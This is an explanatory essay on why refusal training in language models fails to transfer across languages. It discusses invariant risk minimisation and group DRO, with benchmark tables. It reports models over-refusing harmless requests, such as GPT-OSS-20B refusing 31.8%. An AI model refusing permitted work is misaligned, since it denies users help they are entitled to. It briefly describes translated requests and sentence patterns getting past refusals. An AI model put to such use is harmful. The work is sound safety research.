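# Treating Languages as Training Environments for Learning Invariant Refusal Behaviour

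## Refusal training and its failure in other languages

Refusal training is the tuning of a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a fraud. Developers do most of it in English, but people use the models in dozens of other languages. A model that reliably declines a request in English may answer the same request in Swahili or another low-resource language, one with little text available for training. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) measured how often models gave harmful answers to requests translated into up to 60 languages. One open model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, gave no harmful answers to 200 harmful requests in English but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated ones.

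Domain generalization, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies when a rule learned from several sources of data, called environments, also holds for a source missing from training. If we treat each language as an environment, the failure of refusal in other languages is an instance of this problem, and we can ask whether the theory predicts which languages refusal training will generalize to.

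### How developers train refusal

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing in many languages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows. The developer collects pairs of a prompt x and a good response y: a refusal where the prompt is harmful, a helpful answer where it is harmless. Training then adjusts the model to lower the loss

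−log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the response y after the prompt x. The loss falls as the good response becomes more probable.

SFT contains no examples of what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which usually comes after it, works on two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. For a harmful request the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer; for a harmless request, a helpful answer is preferable to a refusal. The loss for one such pair is

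−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] ).

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the loss holds the tuned model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's rises above its value under the frozen copy.

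### Two scores

Evaluators score the result by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Lower is better for both. Evaluators need both measures because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, goes some way towards that extreme. Neuwinger and colleagues found an ASR of only 0.4% on translated requests, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers deliberately made the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones by putting innocent terms into the same sentence frame. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, against 91% of the "harmful" ones, so some of the refusals were probably reasonable, which would make the true over-refusal rate lower.

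If one treats refusal as a plain yes-or-no decision, the two scores combine into a single error rate. Where p is the share of harmful requests in the test,

error = p × ASR + (1 − p) × over-refusal.

When half the requests are harmful and half are harmless, GPT-OSS-20B errs on 16.1% and Olmo on 9.2%, although Olmo's ASR is more than thirty times as high. GPT-OSS-20B scores better only if one harmful answer is weighted at least a little more than twice as heavily as one needless refusal. Many developers would accept that weighting for a question about explosives, but perhaps not for one about medicines. Choosing p and the weights requires a judgement about how the model will be used, which is a good reason to report the two scores separately. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra improved on both, handling unsafe requests more safely and refusing fewer harmless ones.

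Training can lower the ASR while raising over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues tuned several open models on multilingual refusals and harmless answers, first with SFT and then with DPO on responses sampled from the tuned model itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, SFT cut the multilingual ASR from 15.9% to 1.7% but raised over-refusal from 4.5% to 14.1%. DPO then brought over-refusal down to 5.3%, with the ASR at 2.0%. In Olmo-3-7B, the ASR fell from 21.5% to 2.9% over the two stages, but over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after SFT and was still 19.8% after DPO. Training also lowered Llama's score on a school mathematics test from 84.0% to 68.5%.

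### The formal question

Let e be a language and Rᵉ(θ) the average loss in that language of a model with parameters θ. The loss may be one of the training losses above or the error rate. Let T be the set of languages in the refusal-training data, often English and a few others, and D the much larger set of languages in which people will use the model.

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all the examples and minimizes their average loss, which is the same as minimizing

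Σ wₑ Rᵉ(θ), summed over the languages e in T,

where wₑ is the share of the examples that are in language e. If a developer has 9,900 examples in English and 100 in Swahili, Swahili carries a weight of 1%. A language outside T has no term in the sum at all.

The developer, however, wants a low loss in every language of D, which the ERM objective does not guarantee. Suppose one model refuses because it detects the harm in a request, and another because the request contains English words that tend to occur in harmful requests. Both can have the same loss on English data, but they will behave quite differently in Swahili. The English words are a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the right response in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. English examples alone may not separate the two models, so if refusal does transfer, the explanation must lie partly outside the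 objective, in the variety of the training languages, in what the model learned during pretraining, or in some further constraint on the solution.

The method of summarising results over D also matters, because an average can hide a very bad result in one language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) showed this by adding a worst-language column to another group's results from 2024. Vicuna, an early open chat model, averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness over ten languages, but scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. The ranking of models could also depend on the measure used. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). These models are long obsolete, but any average over languages can hide such differences, including the newer averages below.

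### Three meanings of "unseen"

A language may be absent from the safety-tuning data but common in the pretraining data, as Italian is when a developer tunes refusal only in English. It may be scarce in pretraining, whether or not someone has since added safety examples in it, for instance by machine translation. Or it may be missing from both. Almost every study of refusal tests languages of the first kind, and "unseen language" normally refers to these.

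A model that can summarize an Italian newspaper but still answers a harmful request in Italian has presumably understood the request and failed to refuse it. In a language it barely met in pretraining, the model may not understand the request at all. Its reply may then be too garbled to help anyone, and the ASR will be low for a reason unrelated to safety. Results for unseen languages like Italian are therefore weak evidence about languages that were rare in pretraining, and Neuwinger and colleagues note that transfer from other languages helps less in extremely low-resource settings.

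Even showing that a language was absent from safety tuning is hard, because researchers often start from a model that its developer has already tuned for chat. The developer's training data may well have included a language that the researchers' own data leaves out. Starting from a base model, which has only been pretrained, removes most of this doubt.

### The size of the gap

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and others reported a gap in refusal between English and other languages in a commercial model. Deng et al., Shen et al. and Wang et al. published further evidence in 2024. Most safety research still covered only English. In a survey of nearly 300 publications from the main computational-linguistics conferences and workshops, Yong and colleagues counted 6 English-only safety papers in 2020 and 1 that covered any other language; by 2024 the figures were 118 and 35. Half of the English-only papers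 did not name the language they studied. Among 24 leading chat models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

Neuwinger and colleagues made the widest recent measurements. The table shows their results, in percent, on requests derived from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The translated column shows the average across languages.

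| Model | ASR, original English | ASR, translated | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-70B-Instruct | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |

The safety gap between English and other languages varies by model. Olmo is far less safe outside English, Llama is less safe in English, and Qwen shows hardly any difference. The direction of Gemma's gap depends on the test. On a second set of 500 requests, its ASR rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation. Some of these differences may have little to do with language. The English requests are the originals, whereas the translated versions come from sentence frames that the researchers refilled with other harmful terms. They found that the choice of terms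 often determined whether a model complied.

A safety gap between languages can appear even when neither language is short of text. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families in English and Italian, and most did worse in Italian. SFT on English safety data sometimes failed to improve their behaviour in Italian and made some models worse.

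Anthropic's figures for its own models show much smaller differences between languages, but cover far fewer languages. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response in seven languages. This ranged from 97.53% in Chinese to 98.06% in Hindi, with English at 97.64%. The model refused between 0.03% and 0.08% of harmless requests, depending on the language. Two months earlier, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.6 was least safe in English among the same seven languages, at 99.11% compared with 99.87% in Arabic. That model also refused 1.09% of harmless requests in Arabic but only 0.37% in English, so its higher safety score in Arabic may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

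Anthropic acknowledged that scores on these tests are near the ceiling, and it ran its harder versions for both models in English only. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 94.67% harmless responses and zero over-refusal when the model runs without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds. With the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product, the figures are 99.53% and 0.34%. Both sets of figures are totals over the seven languages, so they don't show any gap between languages.

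All seven languages (the others are French, Korean and Russian) have plenty of text available for training. Anthropic began reporting accuracy in low-resource languages with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, but its refusal results for that model cover only the usual seven. So these figures show almost no gap, which is good evidence about Arabic or Hindi but hardly any about low-resource languages such as Swahili.

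### Five views of transfer

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) seeks one predictor that is optimal in every training environment. Using it with languages as the environments assumes that they share a single rule for refusal and that training can find this rule by comparing them. Advocates of worst-group training would minimize the loss on the language where the model performs worst. Sceptics of invariance penalties expect them to do no better than well-tuned empirical risk minimization (ERM). Others argue that if pretraining already leads a model to represent a request in Swahili much as it represents the English version, refusal learned in English should transfer without any special method. Still others doubt that a single rule exists, because what counts as harmful differs between languages and the places where people speak them.

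The views differ on whether adding languages to refusal training also makes refusal more reliable in the languages still left out. On the IRM view it should, provided the added languages are varied enough to expose spurious features. On the pretraining view, the benefit depends more on how capable the model already is in the omitted language. Worst-group training offers no guarantee for a language outside its groups. The views also differ on whether a method that makes languages agree does better than ordinary tuning on the same multilingual data. IRM's supporters expect a gain and the sceptics expect none, while those who see harm as partly local expect forced agreement to cause mistakes wherever the right response differs.

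## The view that languages are environments sharing one rule for refusal

A request for help with fraud is as harmful in Swahili as in English. If that holds for harmful requests in general, one rule for refusal is correct in every language, and a model that refuses them in English but not in Swahili has probably learned a spurious feature instead. Such a feature's correlation with harm should vary across languages and may be strong in one but weak in another, so training data in several languages contain evidence about which features to ignore. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the best-known method for using that evidence.

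Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) formalize this premise in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*. They group a request with all its faithful translations into one class, which people must define before looking at the model. The model refuses request x whenever its refusal score M(x) is above zero. Margin invariance means that every member of a class has the same score, while decision invariance means only that the scores all fall on the same side of zero. A model that scores a request 3.0 in English and 0.4 in Swahili lacks margin invariance but still refuses both times. Safety requires only decision invariance, so the view is easier to defend than it may look.

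Some evidence also suggests that models already contain a shared rule. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages (2025)* reports that refusal directions carry over well between languages in which a model has had safety training. A refusal direction is a direction in the model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ.

### From causes to invariant predictors

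The idea comes from causal statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) wanted to find the direct causes of a quantity Y among many measured variables, using data from several experimental settings. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same whatever happens to the other variables, provided nobody interferes with Y itself. The distribution of Y given one of its effects may change between settings.

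Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests for each subset of variables whether a single regression of Y on that subset fits every setting, with the same coefficients and error distribution. It keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. All of these are direct causes, with a probability that the researcher sets in advance. The method depends on differences between the settings. If the settings are identical, many subsets can pass, including the empty one, and then no variable is common to all of them.

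This method does not carry over directly to text because it needs a list of meaningful variables, and a prompt is a string of word pieces, hardly any of which causes harm by itself. The number of subsets also grows exponentially with the length of the list. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore let a neural network learn the variables. They imagine two collections of photographs in which 80% and 90% of the cows stand on green pasture. A network trained on the pooled photographs may learn to recognize grass. But the share of cows on grass differs between the collections, while the shape of a cow does not, so comparing the two would show that grass is an unreliable cue. Pooling the photographs loses this information, as does pooling refusal data from twenty languages without recording the language of each example.

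To define an invariant predictor, split the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. As before, Rᵉ is the average loss in language e. The representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single classifier w satisfies

w ∈ argmin over v of Rᵉ(v∘Φ), for every environment e.

In other words, a developer who kept the features fixed and looked for the best classifier in each language separately could choose the same one every time. For the usual losses, this means that inputs with the same feature value h must have the same average label in every environment where h occurs. If 70% of the English requests with a certain feature value are harmful, then 70% of the Hindi requests with that value must be harmful too. The condition does not constrain feature values that occur in only one language, which matters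 a good deal for refusal.

IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total loss:

minimize Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summed over e in T,
subject to w ∈ argmin over v of Rᵉ(v∘Φ) for every e in T.

This optimization has two levels. The outer level chooses Φ and w, while the inner level checks, for each training language, that no other classifier would do better on the same features. The total loss excludes useless solutions. For example, if half the requests in every language are harmful, a representation that maps every request to the same value passes the check but does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

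In a language model, Φ can be the body of the network and w the final layer, which turns the internal state into probabilities for the next token. *Learning from Mistakes (2026)* formulates IRM this way, treating kinds of reasoning error as the environments. For refusal, it is simpler to treat w as a yes-or-no decision about whether to refuse, because refusals in Hindi and English begin with different words.

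### Two penalties

Solving the two-level problem directly would require a separate optimization for every language at every step. The split between w and Φ is also partly arbitrary, since doubling the features and halving the classifier's weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues use this freedom to fix w at the number 1 and let Φ produce the prediction itself. Their practical version, IRMv1, minimizes

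Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ].

The derivative measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would lower the loss in language e. If it is zero in every language, choosing a separate scaling for each language would not lower the loss, and the fixed classifier passes the check. λ sets the weight of this penalty. At λ = 0, the method reduces to ERM with equal weight on every language.

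*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (2020)* introduced a simpler penalty, V-REx, which compares the losses directly:

β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ) + Σ Rᵉ,

where m is the number of training environments. At β = 0 this is again ordinary training; as β grows, equality between the losses counts for more and their size for less. The variance falls when the worst language improves, but it also falls when the best one gets worse, and V-REx may well raise the loss in the best environment. The paper defends this as sometimes necessary to make a model give up a spurious feature. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, who treated prompt formats as environments for safety training, regard it as a defect and changed the penalty to prevent it.

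Both penalties worked on a test designed for the purpose. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured each digit so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set, because the network had learned to rely on colour. IRMv1 scored 70.8% and 66.9% respectively. No predictor that ignores colour can exceed 75% on this task, and a network trained only on grey images reached 73.0%. V-REx later scored 68.7% on the test set.

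### Text sources as environments

*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to language models, using different sources of text as the environments. It adapted a version of IRM from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) that needs no penalty. Each environment has its own output layer, and the model's prediction is the average over all of them. Training cycles through the environments, and each batch updates only the shared body of the network and the output layer for that batch's environment.

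The researchers continued training two small models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words. In one experiment, the environments were clean Wikipedia articles and Wikipedia pages full of HTML code. The researchers measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the missing words, so lower is better. On clean text, DistilBERT's perplexity was 4.71 with ordinary training and 4.43 with the invariant method. RoBERTa's was 3.93 and 3.66, respectively.

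Another experiment is closer to the problem of refusal because the researchers knew exactly which correlation they wanted to remove. One environment was ordinary text, and the other was text with gendered words such as "he" and "she" swapped. They measured bias as how strongly the model preferred one word of such a pair when the context gave no reason to. When the swapped text was a quarter the size of the ordinary text, DistilBERT's bias was 0.372 after ordinary training and 0.309 after invariant training. Ordinary training reached 0.308 only when the two environments were equal in size. Invariant training on unbalanced data therefore reduced bias about as much as ordinary training on balanced data, as expected under this view. The result for RoBERTa is weaker, with a bias of 0.317 after ordinary training and 0.290 after invariant training. Averaging several output layers, without the special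 order of updates, already lowered its bias to 0.291, so the invariance method itself added almost nothing.

The gains were smaller with natural sources. After training on eleven kinds of text, DistilBERT had a perplexity of 30.32 on kinds it had not seen, compared with 31.52 for ordinary training. Its average score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose only from 72.12 to 72.45. These are old, small models that do not write answers or refuse requests. As recently as June 2026, *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation (2026)* described IRM and V-REx as methods designed mainly for classification in vision and tabular data.

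### An illustration with two training languages

The following illustration uses invented figures. A developer trains refusal in English and Hindi, and people also use the model in Swahili. Let y = +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, with equal numbers of both in every language. The model can use two features, also coded +1 and −1:

- Harmful content agrees with the label 85% of the time in all three languages. The agreement is imperfect because labels are noisy, as human raters' disagreement with many of Neuwinger and colleagues' labels showed.
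- A surface cue, such as a stock phrase, agrees with the label 95% of the time in English and 90% in Hindi, but only 20% in Swahili, where the phrase is more common in harmless requests.

For features coded in this way, the correlation c with the label is twice the agreement, minus 1. It is 0.7 for content in every language, and 0.9 in English, 0.8 in Hindi and −0.6 in Swahili for the cue.

Suppose that the model predicts a times one of the features. The average squared loss is then

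R(a) = 1 − 2ac + a²,

which is lowest at a = c. To obtain the IRMv1 penalty, multiply the prediction by w, differentiate with respect to w and set w = 1. The result is 2a(a − c), which is zero when a = c or when a = 0.

If the developer pools equal amounts of English and Hindi, the best weight for the cue is the average of its two correlations, a = 0.85, and the best weight for content is a = 0.7.

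| | Cue, a = 0.85 | Content, a = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss in English | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Loss in Hindi | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Gradient in English | −0.085 | 0 |
| Gradient in Hindi | +0.085 | 0 |
| Loss in Swahili (unseen) | 2.74 | 0.51 |

ERM selects the cue because it has the lower loss in both training languages. In Swahili, however, the cue is wrong on 80% of requests and has a loss of 2.74, far worse than the loss of 1 from always predicting zero. Content is wrong on 15% of requests, as in the other languages. Counting one training language more heavily would not solve the problem, because the cue's weight would stay between 0.8 and 0.9.

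The gradients that IRM uses show that a slightly larger weight on the cue would reduce the loss in English and a slightly smaller one would reduce it in Hindi, whereas the best weight on content is the same in both languages. The difference is small, so IRM selects the content-based model only when the penalty weight λ exceeds about 32. V-REx also selects this model when β is large enough, because its loss is the same in both languages while the cue-based model's loss differs. Under either method, the average training loss rises from 0.28 to 0.51, so a developer who judges the methods by performance in English and Hindi would reject the better model.

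A real model can use both features at once. If their errors are independent, ERM gives content a weight of 0.30 and the cue 0.67. The model then follows the cue whenever the two disagree, and it is still wrong on 80% of Swahili requests. If the developer instead forces both IRMv1 gradients to zero, the only solutions are to ignore both features or to use content alone with a weight of 0.7. The content solution has the lower loss, so here IRM finds exactly the right rule from two languages without seeing any Swahili.

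### When the second language is a translation

If the only change is that the Hindi data are an exact translation of the English data, and the cue survives translation, then the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time in both languages. Its best weight is therefore 0.9 in both. At that weight, the gradient is zero in both languages and the two losses are equal, so the IRM and V-REx penalties are both zero. Both methods select the cue, which has a loss of 0.19, over content, which has a loss of 0.51, however large λ or β is. In Swahili the loss is 2.89, slightly higher than before.

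Peters and colleagues warned about this case, in which the settings are identical. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about two random samples from one dataset, which are not really different environments. Translation is a convenient way to produce safety data in many languages, but twenty translations of one English dataset may contain little more variety than the original.

Some cues do stop predicting the label when the data is translated. Suppose the cue is an English word that never appears in the Hindi data. Its correlation with the label is 0.9 in English and zero in Hindi. The best pooled weight is then 0.45, with an average loss of 0.80, so ERM already favours content without any penalty. The invariance penalties are useful between these extremes, for cues that predict harm well in every training language but not equally well. Nobody seems to know how many cues in real refusal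 data are of this kind.

Language models do rely on cues of wording and sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on data in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of facts correctly in the usual pattern and 40% in a pattern from another area. Replacing key words with their opposites, which ruined the meaning but kept the pattern, hardly affected its answers. They also used such patterns to get past refusals in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o. A sentence pattern may change in Hindi, which has a different word order, but the topic of a request and the difference between a blunt command and a polite question will usually survive translation.

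Writing the requests independently in each language would make the cues more likely to vary. A cheaper option is to rephrase the translations so that a stock phrase is common among harmful requests in one language and rare among them in another. Both approaches cost more than machine translation, and any comparison between IRM and simply adding more data should include that cost.

### When language itself predicts refusal

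The opposite problem arises when a developer writes refusals mostly in English but collects harmless requests from users worldwide. If the training data contains 1,000 harmful requests, 900 in English and 100 in Hindi, and 1,000 harmless requests, 100 in English and 900 in Hindi, the rule "refuse if the request is in English" agrees with the label 90% of the time, more often than a rule based on content does. A model that learns this rule will refuse harmless requests in English and answer harmful ones in Swahili.

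IRM fails to remove this feature, even though the developer has already separated the data by language. If the feature is coded as +1 for English and −1 for any other language, its correlation with the label is 0.8 in both the English data, where most requests are harmful, and the Hindi data, where most are harmless. At a = 0.8 both gradients are zero and both losses are 0.36, lower than the 0.51 for content, so the rule passes both IRMv1 and V-REx. It passes because of the gap in the definition of an invariant predictor. English and Hindi requests never share a value of this feature, so there is nothing to compare. With more languages in unequal proportions, a model that recognizes each language and predicts its average label would still pass the IRM test, although V-REx would usually detect a difference in loss.

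Peyrard and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their one experiment that used languages as environments. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on 10,000 Wikipedia articles in English and 10,000 in Farsi, and its perplexity on held-out articles in the two languages fell from 14.56 to 6.44. They suggest that the model may have learned to recognize the languages and treat them separately, which is close to the opposite of learning a shared rule. The higher figure also comes from the model before any further training, so ordinary training on the same articles might have produced much of the improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence for invariance across languages.

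Information about a prompt's language seems to be readily available when a model determines whether to refuse. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) studied three models in eight languages using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into separate features. It looked for features that predict a harmful or safe response and for others that predict the language of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two groups pointed in similar directions in the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest. In Gemma-2-9B they stayed largely separate. Removing safety features could also change the language of the answer. These results make it plausible that two of the three models use language as a shortcut, such as refusing because a request is in English, but they do not prove it.

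Balancing the data is a simple remedy that requires no penalty, and for this feature it is better than IRM. If half the requests in every training language are harmful, language alone does not predict whether a request is harmful, so relying on it does not lower the loss in ordinary training.

### Five conditions

For IRM to find a rule for refusal that also works in unseen languages, five conditions have to hold.

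The same rule must determine the label in every language. Peters and colleagues allow any change to the inputs but none to the way the target depends on its causes. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this slightly by letting the amount of noise vary, as long as the average label given the causes stays the same. If the right response to the same request differs between two languages, no predictor based on content alone is invariant, and IRM will discard or weaken a feature that it should keep.

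The rule must also look the same in the model's representation, which is a stronger requirement. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, even where the refusal direction is shared. Suppose the model understands Hindi less well, so its content feature agrees with the label 85% of the time in English but only 75% in Hindi. The best pooled weight is 0.6, and the gradients are −0.12 in English and +0.12 in Hindi. These are larger than the surface cue's gradients in the illustration, so IRM would treat content as less stable than the surface cue. Ahnouch and Elaachak found a related problem in a real multilingual encoder, where a linear readout that ignored all differences between translations hurt performance on new data, while a less strict version did not.

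The spurious features must vary enough between the training languages for the difference to show up in the data. The developer from the previous section has 9,900 examples in English and 100 in Swahili. With 100 examples, an agreement of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a difference of 5 points from English could easily be chance. Content will also appear to vary by a few points even when it doesn't. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance? (2021)* raises this problem of finite samples. It also gives a simple setting in which IRM selects a predictor that generalizes worse, which adds to the sceptics' proofs and benchmarks.

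Training must include enough environments. The main theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, which covers linear regression, requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number that the representation keeps. For an internal state of 4,096 numbers, about the size in an 8-billion-parameter model, and a representation that keeps half of them, that is more than 2,050 languages. No developer has refusal data in nearly that many. But the theorem's condition is sufficient, not necessary. In the two-feature illustration, its condition would require more than three languages, yet two were enough. Two environments were also enough for the coloured digits. Arjovsky and colleagues had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear networks, so we can't tell from this theory whether ten languages are enough.

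Finally, the representation must map requests in the unseen language to feature values that are familiar from training. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proved that without such overlap in the invariant features, no algorithm can guarantee generalization in linear classification. The illustration assumed this overlap by letting the content feature be +1 or −1 in Swahili, just as in English. A model that barely understands Swahili may represent a harmful request with an internal state that never occurred in training, and whether the classifier responds correctly is then a matter of chance. Italian probably meets this condition in most current models, but a language rare in pretraining may not. The IRM objective cannot teach a model to read Swahili from examples in English and Hindi, so that ability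 has to come from pretraining.

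## The view that training should protect the worst-served language

A developer who tunes refusal in several languages can lower the average loss without making every language safer. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama-3.1 on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, before and after the DPO stage of their tuning. The average ASR outside English fell from 1.2% to 0.9%. In Arabic, Korean and Thai it fell from 1.7% to 0.5%, but in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese it rose from 1.6% to 1.7%. These rates are all low, but a model with a higher ASR could show the same pattern.

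Worst-group training is meant to prevent this. The standard method is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), with each language as a group.

### The objective and the algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average loss with the largest one:

minimize over θ: max Rᵉ(θ), over the languages e in T.

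An equivalent form uses weights qₑ that are non-negative and sum to 1:

minimize over θ: max over q of Σ qₑ Rᵉ(θ).

For any fixed model, the maximum is reached by putting all the weight on the language with the highest loss, so the two forms agree. The second form leads to a practical algorithm that alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. At each step it draws an example from some language e and computes the example's loss ℓ. It multiplies qₑ by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and divides all the weights by their sum. Then it takes a gradient step on the model, scaled by qₑ.

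Suppose there are three training languages with equal starting weights and η = 1, and that the algorithm updates all three weights at once.

| | English | Hindi | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| exp(loss) | 1.22 | 1.49 | 2.72 |
| New weight | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Swahili now has half the weight in the next model update. If its loss drops below the others, its weight shrinks again. If the losses stayed the same, Swahili would have 99.7% of the weight after ten updates. Real step sizes are much smaller than 1, but the weights still drift towards any language whose loss stays highest.

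The algorithm adds less than 5% to the training time. Sagawa and colleagues proved that it converges for convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, found a faster algorithm and proved that no other can beat its rate by more than a constant factor. Under their bound, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups once there are many. Protecting sixty languages may therefore take far more data than protecting six.

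### What the guarantee covers

If the worst loss in any training language is L, then for every set of weights q,

Σ qₑ Rᵉ(θ) ≤ L.

With the losses in the table, a user population that is 50% English, 30% Hindi and 20% Swahili has an average loss of 0.42. The average cannot exceed 1.0, whatever the proportions become. This bound helps a developer who doesn't know who will use the model, but it applies to the true losses, and the developer has only estimates from a finite sample.

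Yoruba requests are not a mixture of English, Hindi and Swahili requests, so the bound does not apply to them. Loss in a language the bound does not cover can be high, as in the previous section's illustration, where a surface cue predicts harm better than content does in English and Hindi but is usually wrong in Swahili. When group DRO is trained on English and Hindi, the lowest worst-case loss it can reach is 0.36 with the cue alone and 0.51 with content alone, so it selects the cue. The resulting loss in Swahili is 2.60, hardly better than the 2.74 of ordinary training. If the model can use both features, group DRO gives the cue a weight of 0.59 and content 0.37, so the cue still determines the prediction whenever the two disagree.

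The result changes once the training data includes Swahili, even in small amounts. With 9,900 English examples and 100 Swahili ones, ordinary training still selects the cue, because the cue's average loss is 0.22. Group DRO converges to weights of 40% for English and 60% for Swahili. At those weights the cue's correlation with the label is 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0, so the model relies on content alone, even if it can use both features. Group DRO can therefore remove a spurious feature that fails in at least one training language, but not one that works fairly well in all of them.

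A guarantee for an unseen language needs a further assumption about the model's representation Φ. If Φ maps Yoruba requests to the same joint distribution of features and labels as some mixture of the training languages, the bound also holds for Yoruba. If the match is only approximate, let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The error rate in Yoruba is then at most L + δ, where L is now the worst training-language error rate. With L = 5% and δ = 30%, the guarantee weakens to an error rate of at most 35%. The group DRO objective does not make δ small, so, as with IRM, the match probably has to come from pretraining.

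The choice of groups also matters. Sagawa and colleagues grouped their data by each combination of a label and a value of a feature they already knew to be spurious, rather than by source alone. The equivalent for refusal is to split each language into harmful and harmless requests, which gives two groups per language. The bound then holds for any share of harmful requests as well as any mixture of languages.

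With this split, group DRO also rejects the rule "refuse if the request is in English", which passed the IRM test in the previous section. That rule is wrong on every harmful Hindi request and every harmless English one, so two of the four groups have a very high loss. If each language were a single group, the rule's loss would be 0.36 in both, and group DRO would select it over a rule based on content.

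### Why large networks need regularization

A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the group weights make little difference. Sagawa and colleagues found this in two image tasks and one language task. In Waterbirds, the network distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds in the training images appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the network identifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

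The researchers then stopped the networks from fitting the data so closely, either by strongly penalizing large parameters or by ending training early. The table shows accuracy on the worst test group, in percent.

| Task and training | ERM | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
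| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularization by itself did not help the worst group, and on the image tasks it made ordinary training worse. It helped group DRO because a model that cannot fit everything must fit some groups less well to fit others better, and the weights determine which. On MultiNLI, only early stopping worked. This is encouraging for refusal training because developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data.

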